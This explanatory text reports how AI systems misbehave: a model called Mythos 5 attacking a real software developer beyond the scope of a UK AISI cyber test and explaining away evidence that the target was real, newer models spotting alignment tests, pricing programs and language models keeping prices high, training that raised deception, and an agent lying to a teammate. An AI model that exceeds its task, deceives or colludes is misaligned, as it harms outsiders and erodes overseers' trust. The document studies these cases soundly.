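The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered in July 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked people outside one of the institute's tests. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software developer unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

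Mythos 5 had described its target as part of the simulation, so it may have been mistaken. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test. This did not lower the rate of attack, and with all 16 pieces the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, with about four pieces it answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

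Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, a clear gap between answers and behaviour remained in just three models, including Mythos 5.

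None of this is evidence of ill will. The attack resembles the case of the van and the bridge, because the developer's software was a possible way to reach the data. The model may well have intended to interfere with the software as a means, without seeking harm to the developer for its own sake. A direct test for ill will would offer the model an equally good route that harmed nobody, and it would be much more worrying if the model still chose the harmful one.

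Indifference fits the replays better. An agent that gave real weight to the harm should have found the attack less attractive after learning that the victim was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 other simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the reasoning of several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

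The model may instead have acted on a false belief that it was unwilling to give up. It often gave bad arguments that the developer was simulated. It treated an invitation to contribute to the project as a sign of a trap, though real developers often welcome contributions, and it sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence, though that date was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task.

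If Mythos 5 did believe that its target was simulated, it didn't intend to harm a real person. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Mythos 5 had far less excuse, since its own notes indicated that the target was real. A person who explained away that much evidence would seem reckless, or at best negligent.

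The model may also have no single belief about the matter, and may assess it one way when asked directly and another way during a long task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

A further note telling Mythos 5 not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, far more often than the facts had. This suggests that the model responded more to what it was allowed to do than to who would get hurt. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often in the 100 scenarios, but they were also much better at recognising a test of their alignment, so it is unclear whether they attacked less because they give more weight to harm or because they noticed they were being tested.

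### Responsibility gaps

People made decisions that allowed the attack, whatever was going on inside Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the attack with incidents at other organisations and identifies a common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring."

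The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed in *Q&A*, uses the term *responsibility gap* for harm that we can't trace to what any particular person did or failed to do. Suppose that the routing system's developer tested it thoroughly, the medical supplier followed the instructions, and the firm that provided the maps couldn't have known about ambulances. If nobody was careless, there may be nobody to blame for the patient's lost minutes. List asks whether we should treat such harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is liable, or find a way to close the gap.

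The law can already hold a company liable even if no employee, manager or board member is individually liable, and a court can make the company pay. Some countries have extended this to criminal liability. But corporate liability works partly because a company has assets to lose, and List doubts that the same sanction would work on an AI system. Making the system a legal person would therefore not be enough to compensate anybody.

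Shruti Rajagopalan makes a related argument in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years the law has given legal personality to things that aren't human, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. This worked because each had human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act in the world without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable person who answers for them.

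A responsibility gap can also arise when we know exactly who did what. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine fishermen who will destroy the fish stocks if more than a couple of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so each correctly thinks his restraint would make almost no difference. If 100 fishermen each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference, their individual degrees of blame add up to only 0.1. Yet as a group they could easily have saved the fish, so the group's blame is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

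### Judging the risk instead of the intention

Many laws make liability depend on what somebody intended. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way that people do, so these laws might leave the use of AI immune from liability. It proposes judging conduct by objective standards, which don't depend on what the actor had in mind. The law would treat an AI program as a risky agent acting on somebody's behalf and hold the people who design, deploy and use it responsible for the risk.

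One objection is that this either excuses developers or overburdens them, depending on the standard of liability. Suppose a safeguard would cost £1 million and would remove a 1% chance of a £50 million accident, which is an expected loss of £500,000. If the law requires only reasonable care, a developer may be entitled to leave the safeguard out, and the victims of an accident get nothing. If the developer has to pay for all the harm its system does, the safeguard still isn't worth buying, but the victims get compensation. Such strict liability seems fair when the developer controls the system. It is much harsher when a customer has switched off the monitoring, or a stranger has downloaded the model and retrained it.

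The objection shows that no single standard will suit every case, but not that the law needs to find intentions in the machine. A court can divide liability according to who controlled what. The charge that objective standards excuse developers also weakens as evidence accumulates. Now that Järviniemi and colleagues have published their results, a company that gives a similar model unsupervised access to the internet can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack.

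Ignoring intention altogether would be awkward for wrongs such as fraud, which depend on a state of mind, and for the parts of competition law that depend on an agreement. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, without making the system a legal person. The counterfactual test could help. If a sales agent tells a customer something false, a court could ask whether the agent would have said the same thing if the customer were not going to believe it. If the court found that the deception was a means of making the sale, it could still order the company to pay, so this approach conflicts with Ayres and Balkin's less than it first appears.

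Liability mostly applies after somebody has been hurt. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law in the first place. The replays show that teaching an agent what the law is would not be enough, because Mythos 5 could often recognise, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds, and it attacked anyway.

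## How markets and recommendation systems move groups without meaning to

Commuters on a Friday evening can block a motorway as completely as striking lorry drivers who park across it, but only the strikers steer towards that result. A group steers an outcome when it moves it towards a target and would still bring about the result if circumstances changed somewhat. If the police open the hard shoulder, the commuters drive along it and the jam shrinks, while the strikers move a lorry across it to keep the road blocked. One can therefore test whether a group is steering by obstructing the usual route to the result and seeing whether anybody changes their behaviour to restore it.

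The test needs care, because a traffic jam can also come back. If the police clear a road at six and thousands more cars arrive, it will be blocked again by half past. The drivers are trying to get home, and the jam returns only because so many of them want to use the same road. So it matters which changes a result survives, and whether someone acts to restore it or people with other aims keep producing it.

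### Explanations without a designer

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a merchant who invests at home because his money seems safer there, and who picks the most profitable trade he can find. In doing so he adds to the nation's income, "an end which was no part of his intention", as if led by an invisible hand. The philosopher Robert Nozick took up the phrase in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An *invisible-hand explanation*, in his sense, shows how something that looks designed came about without anybody intending it. He called the opposite a hidden-hand explanation, which traces apparently unconnected events to somebody's plan.

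Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978) distinguishes between invisible-hand explanations of how a pattern arises and of why it lasts. For example, a cheesemaker who wants shoes may accept salt for her cheese because she expects the shoemaker to take it. Once enough people do this, everybody has a reason to, and salt becomes money. Groups of language models can settle on conventions in a similar way. Money may last because it makes trade easier for everyone, but this doesn't show that anyone introduced it for that purpose.

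The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known modern example in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Suppose eight households, four of type A and four of type B, live in a row. Each is content if at least half of its next-door neighbours are of its own type. Starting from the left, each discontented household moves to the nearest place in the row where it would be content, and the others shift to make room.

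1. The row begins as A B A B A B A B, and nobody is content.
2. The A at the left end moves past one B to join another A, which gives B A A B A B A B.
3. The B now at the left end moves past the two As, which gives A A B B A B A B.
4. The third A has a B on each side, so it moves past the B on its right, which gives A A B B B A A B.
5. The B at the right end moves past the two As beside it, which gives A A B B B B A A.

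Now everyone is content, so nobody moves. The number of places where an A lives next to a B has fallen from seven to two. Each household wanted only half its neighbours to be like it, but on average three quarters of them are.

If the row had started as A A B B A A B B, nobody would have moved, because it would already have met every household's modest demand. A planner who wanted segregation would have made the few moves needed to separate the two groups completely. The households therefore cause segregation without steering towards it.

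Schelling's model shows that a city can become segregated without a planner, but not that any particular city did. In many American cities, developers wrote racial restrictions into the deeds of houses and banks refused loans in Black neighbourhoods. An invisible-hand explanation can be plausible but wrong, and it may benefit the people who planned the result.

### How pricing programs reached high prices

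The same doubt applies to shops that let programs set their prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two shops selling similar goods that cost 1 to supply. If each shop chose its most profitable price given the other's current price, both would end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

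The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each could choose among 15 prices across this range and slightly beyond it, and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. It could therefore find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each price in each situation, the program kept an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price there, which makes a table of 3,375 entries. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the program corrected the entry it had just used after every round:

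new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry in the next situation)

The 0.95 makes later profit count slightly less than present profit. If the old entry is 5.8, this round's profit is 0.3, and the best entry in the next situation is 6, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.8 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.83.

At first the programs set prices at random. Over time they do this less, and each program more often charges the price with the highest entry. Undercutting the other shop brings a good profit at once, but the entry for undercutting also includes the value of the situation that follows, which falls if the other program tends to respond with a low price. Eventually the entry for undercutting can drop below the entry for keeping the price high.

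The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, their profits reached 70% to 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. With three shops the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. Nobody had told the programs to keep prices high, and they could communicate only through their prices.

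To see what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both go on pricing as they had learned to. Where both had settled at 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. The program that had cut its price also charged a low price in that round, and the two usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, the shop that cut its price lost more than it gained.

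Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is what economists usually mean by collusion. Two further results support this. When the researchers greatly reduced the weight the programs gave to later profit, so that punishment would hardly matter, the extra profit fell to 16%. And after a small cut, both prices went below the cut price before recovering, which is hard to explain if the programs were just gradually returning to their earlier prices.

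### Collusion or poor learning?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found the same high prices and the same drop and recovery after a price cut, but they doubt that this pattern is punishment. When they forced one program to raise its price, which does its rival no harm, the rival's price fell in 960 of the pairs, much as it did after a cut. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance.

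Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the programs against a scripted rival that kept its price high until somebody undercut it, and charged the competitive price ever after. A program that had learned to account for punishment should not have undercut this rival, but 77% of them did so within four rounds. A single price cut rarely raised profit, but a shop that played the best response to its partner's fixed table could have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. The researchers conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the more profitable strategies.

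Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the programs from learning and paired each with one from a different simulation. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Each original pair returns to the high price after a price cut, but the high price does not survive a new rival, so neither program has a habit of keeping prices high that it could take to another market.

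This makes the trained programs look more like Schelling's households than like a cartel. But real programs may keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues paired the programs with new partners and let them keep learning, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. So learning can rebuild high prices after a disturbance that programs can't recover from once they have stopped learning. That is closer to steering, although the target is each shop's own profit, and a high common price is just what pursuing it tends to produce.

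High prices can also come from a mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler programs can reach them without threats or punishment. Such a program uses an incorrect model to estimate how sales depend on price, then charges the price that looks best. Suppose that each of two shops sells 10 units, minus 2 for every pound it charges, plus 1 for every pound its rival charges. If supplying the goods costs nothing, competition leads to a price of £3.33, while a monopolist owning both shops would charge £5. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, a program that ignores its rival's price will estimate that each extra pound reduces sales by only one unit instead of two, and will charge £5.

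Shoppers pay the same whether high prices come from collusion or a mistake, but the cause affects what happens as the pricing programs improve. If prices are high because the programs learn badly, better programs should bring them down. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found something like this in simulations of programs that optimised only for the current round. Prices fell to the competitive level when each program also calculated what it would have earned at the prices it had not charged. If prices are high because the programs have learned that undercutting starts a price war, better programs will presumably learn this too and keep prices high.

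### Petrol stations and language models

The best evidence that this happens in real markets, and not only in simulations, comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how many times a day it changed them. Margins didn't rise at stations with no competitor nearby, or where only one of two competing stations adopted the software. Where both adopted it, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study, and the rise began only about a year later.

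The delay suggests that the programs had to learn, and the lack of any effect on isolated stations makes it unlikely that the software just finds better prices. But nobody outside the companies saw the software, and the same figures could have come from a program that learned to punish, a program that made the mistake in the last example, or a manager who noticed the neighbour's new habits.

Q-learning needs so many rounds of practice that few shops could afford to train it on live customers, but language models don't need this practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of each shop in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues simulated. In each of 300 rounds, the model read recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote down plans for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise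 long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, or of the competitor being a program.

Prices were well above the competitive level, and how far above depended on phrases in the instructions that a shopkeeper might easily overlook. One version repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. Another pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to high prices, but the first led to much higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's.

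Fish and colleagues then examined the models' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To check whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the round again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. This is better evidence than the plans alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. However, the effect is small enough to leave room for other causes.

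In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more capable model, GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. It charged 1.79 on average, still far above the competitive price of 1.47. At least for language models, this counts against the hope that high prices are only a failure to learn. These models may have picked up the idea of a price war from their training text.

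More encouragingly, when the shops had different instructions, the one whose model had the hint about undercutting earned more than its rival. A shopkeeper who experimented with the wording would therefore have a reason to include the hint, which could lower prices somewhat. But they would still be above the competitive level, because both versions of the instructions led to prices above it.

Firms can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which firms run by language models divided the market among themselves, each specialising in different goods, without exchanging messages. Agents that can send messages may collude more openly. Fish and colleagues mention an Andon Labs experiment in which language models used other means of communication to collude.

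### A law that looks for an agreement

Competition law generally forbids firms to *agree* on prices, but it allows a firm to watch its competitors and decide for itself not to undercut them. This rule made sense when firms found it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. If pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating, customers may pay as much as they would under a cartel, with no agreement for regulators to prosecute.

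Courts have so far mostly dealt with an easier case, in which competitors use the same software. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) describes a July 2026 ruling in which the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit allowed hotel guests to pursue a claim against Atlantic City casino hotels. The guests say that the hotels fed confidential data on their rates and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court accepted that using an algorithm isn't unlawful in itself, but it borrowed a comparison from a former competition official: if a person may not collect every firm's secret pricing plans and tell each firm what to charge, perhaps a program may not either. A year earlier, another federal appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels, reasoning that competitors don't restrain trade merely by licensing the same software.

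The largest American dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and a federal court allowed a group of states to continue with their own claims. Daniel Glad, a department official, advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go. Fish and colleagues quote his blunter remark that "'The model did it' is not compliance." PYMNTS's *McDonald's Lawsuit Joins Widespread Legal Challenges to AI Pricing Algorithms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 McDonald's joined the list of companies sued over pricing software.

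Since January 2026, California has barred firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or from coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. New York has banned software that coordinates rents among landlords.

All these measures depend on something the competitors share, whether a supplier, a pool of data or a plan. None clearly covers two shops that run separate programs, each using only public prices. Questioning the shopkeepers wouldn't help much, because they may be entirely honest. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

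Regulators could instead look at the outcome, by requiring firms to test their programs against a range of rivals before deployment or watching for margins that rise after every firm in a market adopts such software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that disrupting the pairing, such as through the entry of a new competitor, would lower prices for a while. But if the programs keep learning, someone would have to keep disrupting them.

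### Recommenders that change their users

A pricing program changes what customers pay, but usually not what they like. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees, can also change that person's tastes. Developers commonly train it on *engagement*, meaning clicks, viewing time and similar measures. It can raise engagement by learning what people already enjoy, or by changing their tastes to suit what it can easily supply.

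Suppose a woman opens an app once a day for 100 days. She clicks on a gardening video 60% of the time, so showing her only gardening would earn 60 clicks. She clicks on angry political videos only 30% of the time at first, but after 30 days of them she is so absorbed that she clicks 80% of the time. Political videos would earn 9 clicks in the first 30 days and 56 in the next 70, for a total of 65. A program trained to maximise only today's clicks will show her gardening, while one trained to maximise the total over 100 days will show her politics. Changing her is then a means to the second program's goal.

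Training a recommender only on the next click can fail to stop it from influencing users' later behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike explained why in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They put learning programs in a small game in which the choice with the higher immediate reward lowers the reward in the next round. A program that learns from one round at a time should always make that choice. But when a second process repeatedly compared a group of programs and copied the most successful, some programs began to give up immediate reward for more reward in later rounds.

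Companies do something similar when they try out several versions of a recommender for a few months and keep the one with the highest engagement. Each version may be optimised only for the next click, yet this selection can favour one that happens to make its users easier to please, even if nobody at the company wants that or notices it. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between environments, so that no program benefited from the changes it had caused.

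In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell proposed checking for such changes in advance. Their method uses records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would alter people's tastes. In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed its users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, and a penalty on unwanted shifts reduced this. Deciding which shifts are unwanted is difficult, because people may welcome some of them, such as a new taste for jazz. Someone therefore has to choose a baseline that people consider harmless, such as how tastes would drift under random recommendations, and the method compares each change with it.

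These were all simulated users, but field experiments on X, formerly Twitter, now show that the order of posts in a feed can change real people's attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, November 2025) recruited 1,256 American volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign and reordered their feeds with a browser extension, which required no help from the company. Some volunteers saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and others saw more. On a 100-point scale, feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer among those who saw fewer of these posts and about two points colder among those who saw more. These changes were small, but the experiment lasted only ten days.

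*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several political questions. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

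This asymmetry may help explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months in 2020, found no clear effect on people's political attitudes. The algorithm might already have influenced those attitudes before the experiments began. An experiment that only removes a recommender can therefore badly underestimate the effect the recommender had.

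Neither experiment on X shows that a recommender changed people because the change was profitable. Users' opinions may have shifted as a side effect of showing them whatever got a reaction. A platform could test this by training one recommender to maximise the next click and another to maximise engagement over a year, then comparing how much each changes its users. If the second changed them more, and in whatever direction raised later engagement, that would be good evidence of steering. Only the companies can easily run this experiment, and they have little reason to publish the result.

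### What competing for an audience does to a model

Market competition also changes the programs themselves, because companies keep the versions that win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects a language model's honesty. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

El and Zou had two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every item, and an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, which generally won more often, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought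 of each version. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives some of the results for the second method.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
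| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were often small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story gave the toll as at least 78.

El and Zou's headline figures make the effect sound larger. Their 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deception rose by only 5.7%. The election figures also combine different runs.

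Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight. The exception is Llama on social media, which became both more accurate and more popular. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age and income, sales pitches still became more misleading and campaign statements more populist. But election disinformation didn't rise on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer.

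The simulated customers predicted real people's preferences reasonably well. In a test with human participants, the trained Llama's product descriptions won 56.2% of 925 comparisons, very close to the simulated figure. But those participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and didn't receive the watch case or find out what it was made of.

The experiment also involved less competition than the paper's title suggests. During training, each model's text competed only with another version by the same model, and no rival company responded by exaggerating more. El and Zou show what selection for an audience's approval can do, which may be the first step in a race to the bottom, but they didn't simulate rivals escalating in response to each other.

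They also did not test whether the models were steering towards deception. Training may just have favoured confident, specific claims, some of which happened to be false. If the audience could read the original product description, a pitch that invented a silicone case would presumably lose, and the same training might make the model more accurate.

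## Groups of AI agents, and when a group is itself an agent

Pricing programs affect one another only through prices, but AI agents that work in teams can also exchange messages and divide up a job. Developers often build such teams from many copies of one model. Experiments with a very simple game suggest that a group of identical agents may not want what each of them wants, so testing one copy may not be enough to show how the group will behave.

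### The naming game

In the naming game, chance picks two players from a population. Each names a word without seeing the other's choice, and both gain points if the words match. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had language models play it with two words to choose from. (Ariel Flint, the first author, is not the Alex Flint who defined optimising systems.)

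Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the results of the model's last five meetings and included an instruction to maximise its own points. It didn't mention a larger population, so no agent had any reason to favour one word over another for the whole group.

Running a million copies of a language model would be extremely expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated simpler players instead. Each remembered meeting can go only four ways, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. For each memory, they recorded how likely the model was to name each word. After checking that players who chose words with those probabilities behaved much like the real models, they ran the simulations with these players.

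The experiments used four models, all now old: Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1. The eleven pairs of words had social meanings. Groups ranged from two agents to a million, and all the agents in a group used the same model. Nearly all the groups ended up using a single word, but often not the one the agents' first choices would suggest.

Some groups amplified a preference their members already had, while others developed one their members lacked. GPT-4o, for example, showed no preference between "White" and "African" in its first choice. But groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98.1%, and groups of a thousand every time.

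Groups could also reverse a preference. Llama agents individually favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference, but the Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and the GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

Larger groups generally made more predictable choices. The outcome became certain at group sizes ranging from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The main exceptions were large Llama groups, which never settled between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

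An earlier study by the same group, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), found that agents with no initial preference could develop a collective one. The newer work adds the reversals and the effect of size.

### Why size can reverse a preference

A simplified game shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent starts with word B 60% of the time. After a match, it repeats the word that matched, and after a mismatch, it says word A 60% of the time.

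If only two such agents play, they both say B on the first attempt with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both say A with probability 0.16. Otherwise they try again, now leaning towards A. Overall, the pair settles on B about 51% of the time.

In a very large population, chance evens out. If a share *p* of the agents says A in one round, and everybody meets a random partner, the share in the next round is

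*p*′ = *p*² + 0.6 × 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term covers agents who have just matched on A, and the second covers those who have just had a mismatch. The share of agents saying A starts at 40%, goes to 44.8%, 49.7% and 54.7%, and keeps rising until everybody says A. So the large population always settles on A, even though its members began by favouring B and a pair of them would settle on B slightly more often than on A.

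Flint and colleagues write the same kind of equation for the real game:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The double sum adds up all the meetings that produce memory *k*. The minus sign is there because agents lose their old memories whenever they play.

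The population can settle into either of two states, one for each word, in which every member remembers only that word. For most models and word pairs, either agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, or both states are stable but a large population that starts with empty memories ends up agreeing on the favoured word. The simplified game is an example of the first case, because if a few agents said A in a population that says B, their number would grow by about a fifth each round. In a small group, chance matches early on can lead to agreement on either word, so the agents' first choices matter more.

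Such outcomes can be worked out from a single agent, because the simulations contain only one model's answers to 1,365 prompts. Quadir therefore overstates the result in a summary for City St George's, University of London, by writing that no amount of testing on single agents will reveal them. Testing misleads when it covers only an agent's first move, before the agent has any experience of a partner, and the tester assumes that the group will share the preference the agent shows there.

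*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises a different doubt about the earlier study. It suggests that a model may recognise the naming game from its training text and reproduce the published result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors..."* (2025), the experimenters accept that training data may shape outcomes in unintended ways, but deny that this rules out real group dynamics. Leakage could well explain why the groups reach agreement. It explains the later results less easily, because standard versions of the game amplify preferences that players already have and, as far as Flint and colleagues know, never create or reverse them.

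Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" in their title to mean a mismatch between what the agents prefer at first and what the group settles on, which may have nothing to do with human values. They take no position on which word would be better. The task is deliberately simple, every agent can meet every other, and each group uses only one model. When agents could add short explanations of their choices, groups still developed preferences that were stronger in larger groups, but the researchers have not yet tested whether reversals also still occur.

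### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Agents in a working team have roles, private information and something to gain. Huang, Jiang and colleagues put small teams of language models into 15 such settings in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026, first titled *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*). The table gives the results for five of these settings.

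| Setting | No prompt told the agents to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | coordinate | Prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5 runs with basic instructions, 0 of 5 with advice to value long-term returns, and 3 of 5 with a patient, reward-seeking persona as well |
| Three agents queue for one processor | form an alliance | The first agent moved the third up the queue in 4 of 6 runs |
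| One drone tells another what a map shows | lie | 72 of 128 reports were false |
| Ten agents and a summariser judge a false news story | follow the majority | The summariser called the story true in 6 of 10 runs |
| Five agents handle a patient's treatment plan in turn | defer to the senior doctor | The wrong plan won in 0 of 10 runs, but in 10 of 10 when prompts called the mistaken doctor highly experienced |

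With only five runs of each version, the difference between one and three cases of high prices could easily be due to chance. The sellers could also message each other, unlike the shops in the pricing experiments.

In the queue, each agent had to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour job. Only 20 hours of cheap processor time were available, and an agent that had just finished a job could move another agent to the front. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other and use all 20 hours, so the second finished no jobs. The first agent sometimes wrote that it was "Creating an ally". At other times it wrote that both choices gave it the same profit, but that helping the third agent would unsettle its competitors at no cost.

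Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, and it was bad for the second agent, but the alliance let two agents finish instead of none. If nobody had jumped the queue, the three six-hour jobs would have taken 18 of the cheap hours, and none of the agents could have afforded its second job. Calling this a "risk" obscures the fact that a group can treat one member badly while doing better as a whole.

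The drone's lies were also less harmful to the team than the figure suggests. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, the two drones together still took the two most valuable squares in every round, and the false reports only ensured that the lying drone got the better one. Nobody had told the drone to lie, but its instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. The second goal gave it a reason to lie, and its partner couldn't check its reports.

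Other teams failed even though their agents' aims did not conflict. In the news experiment, seven of the ten agents relied on popular outlets and three on slower, expert sources. The summariser was told to weigh the evidence, but it often sided with the seven. In the medical experiment, the team failed even though the prompts warned that authorities can be wrong. That failure may not depend on having a group, since a single model that read the same documents with the same label might make the same mistake.

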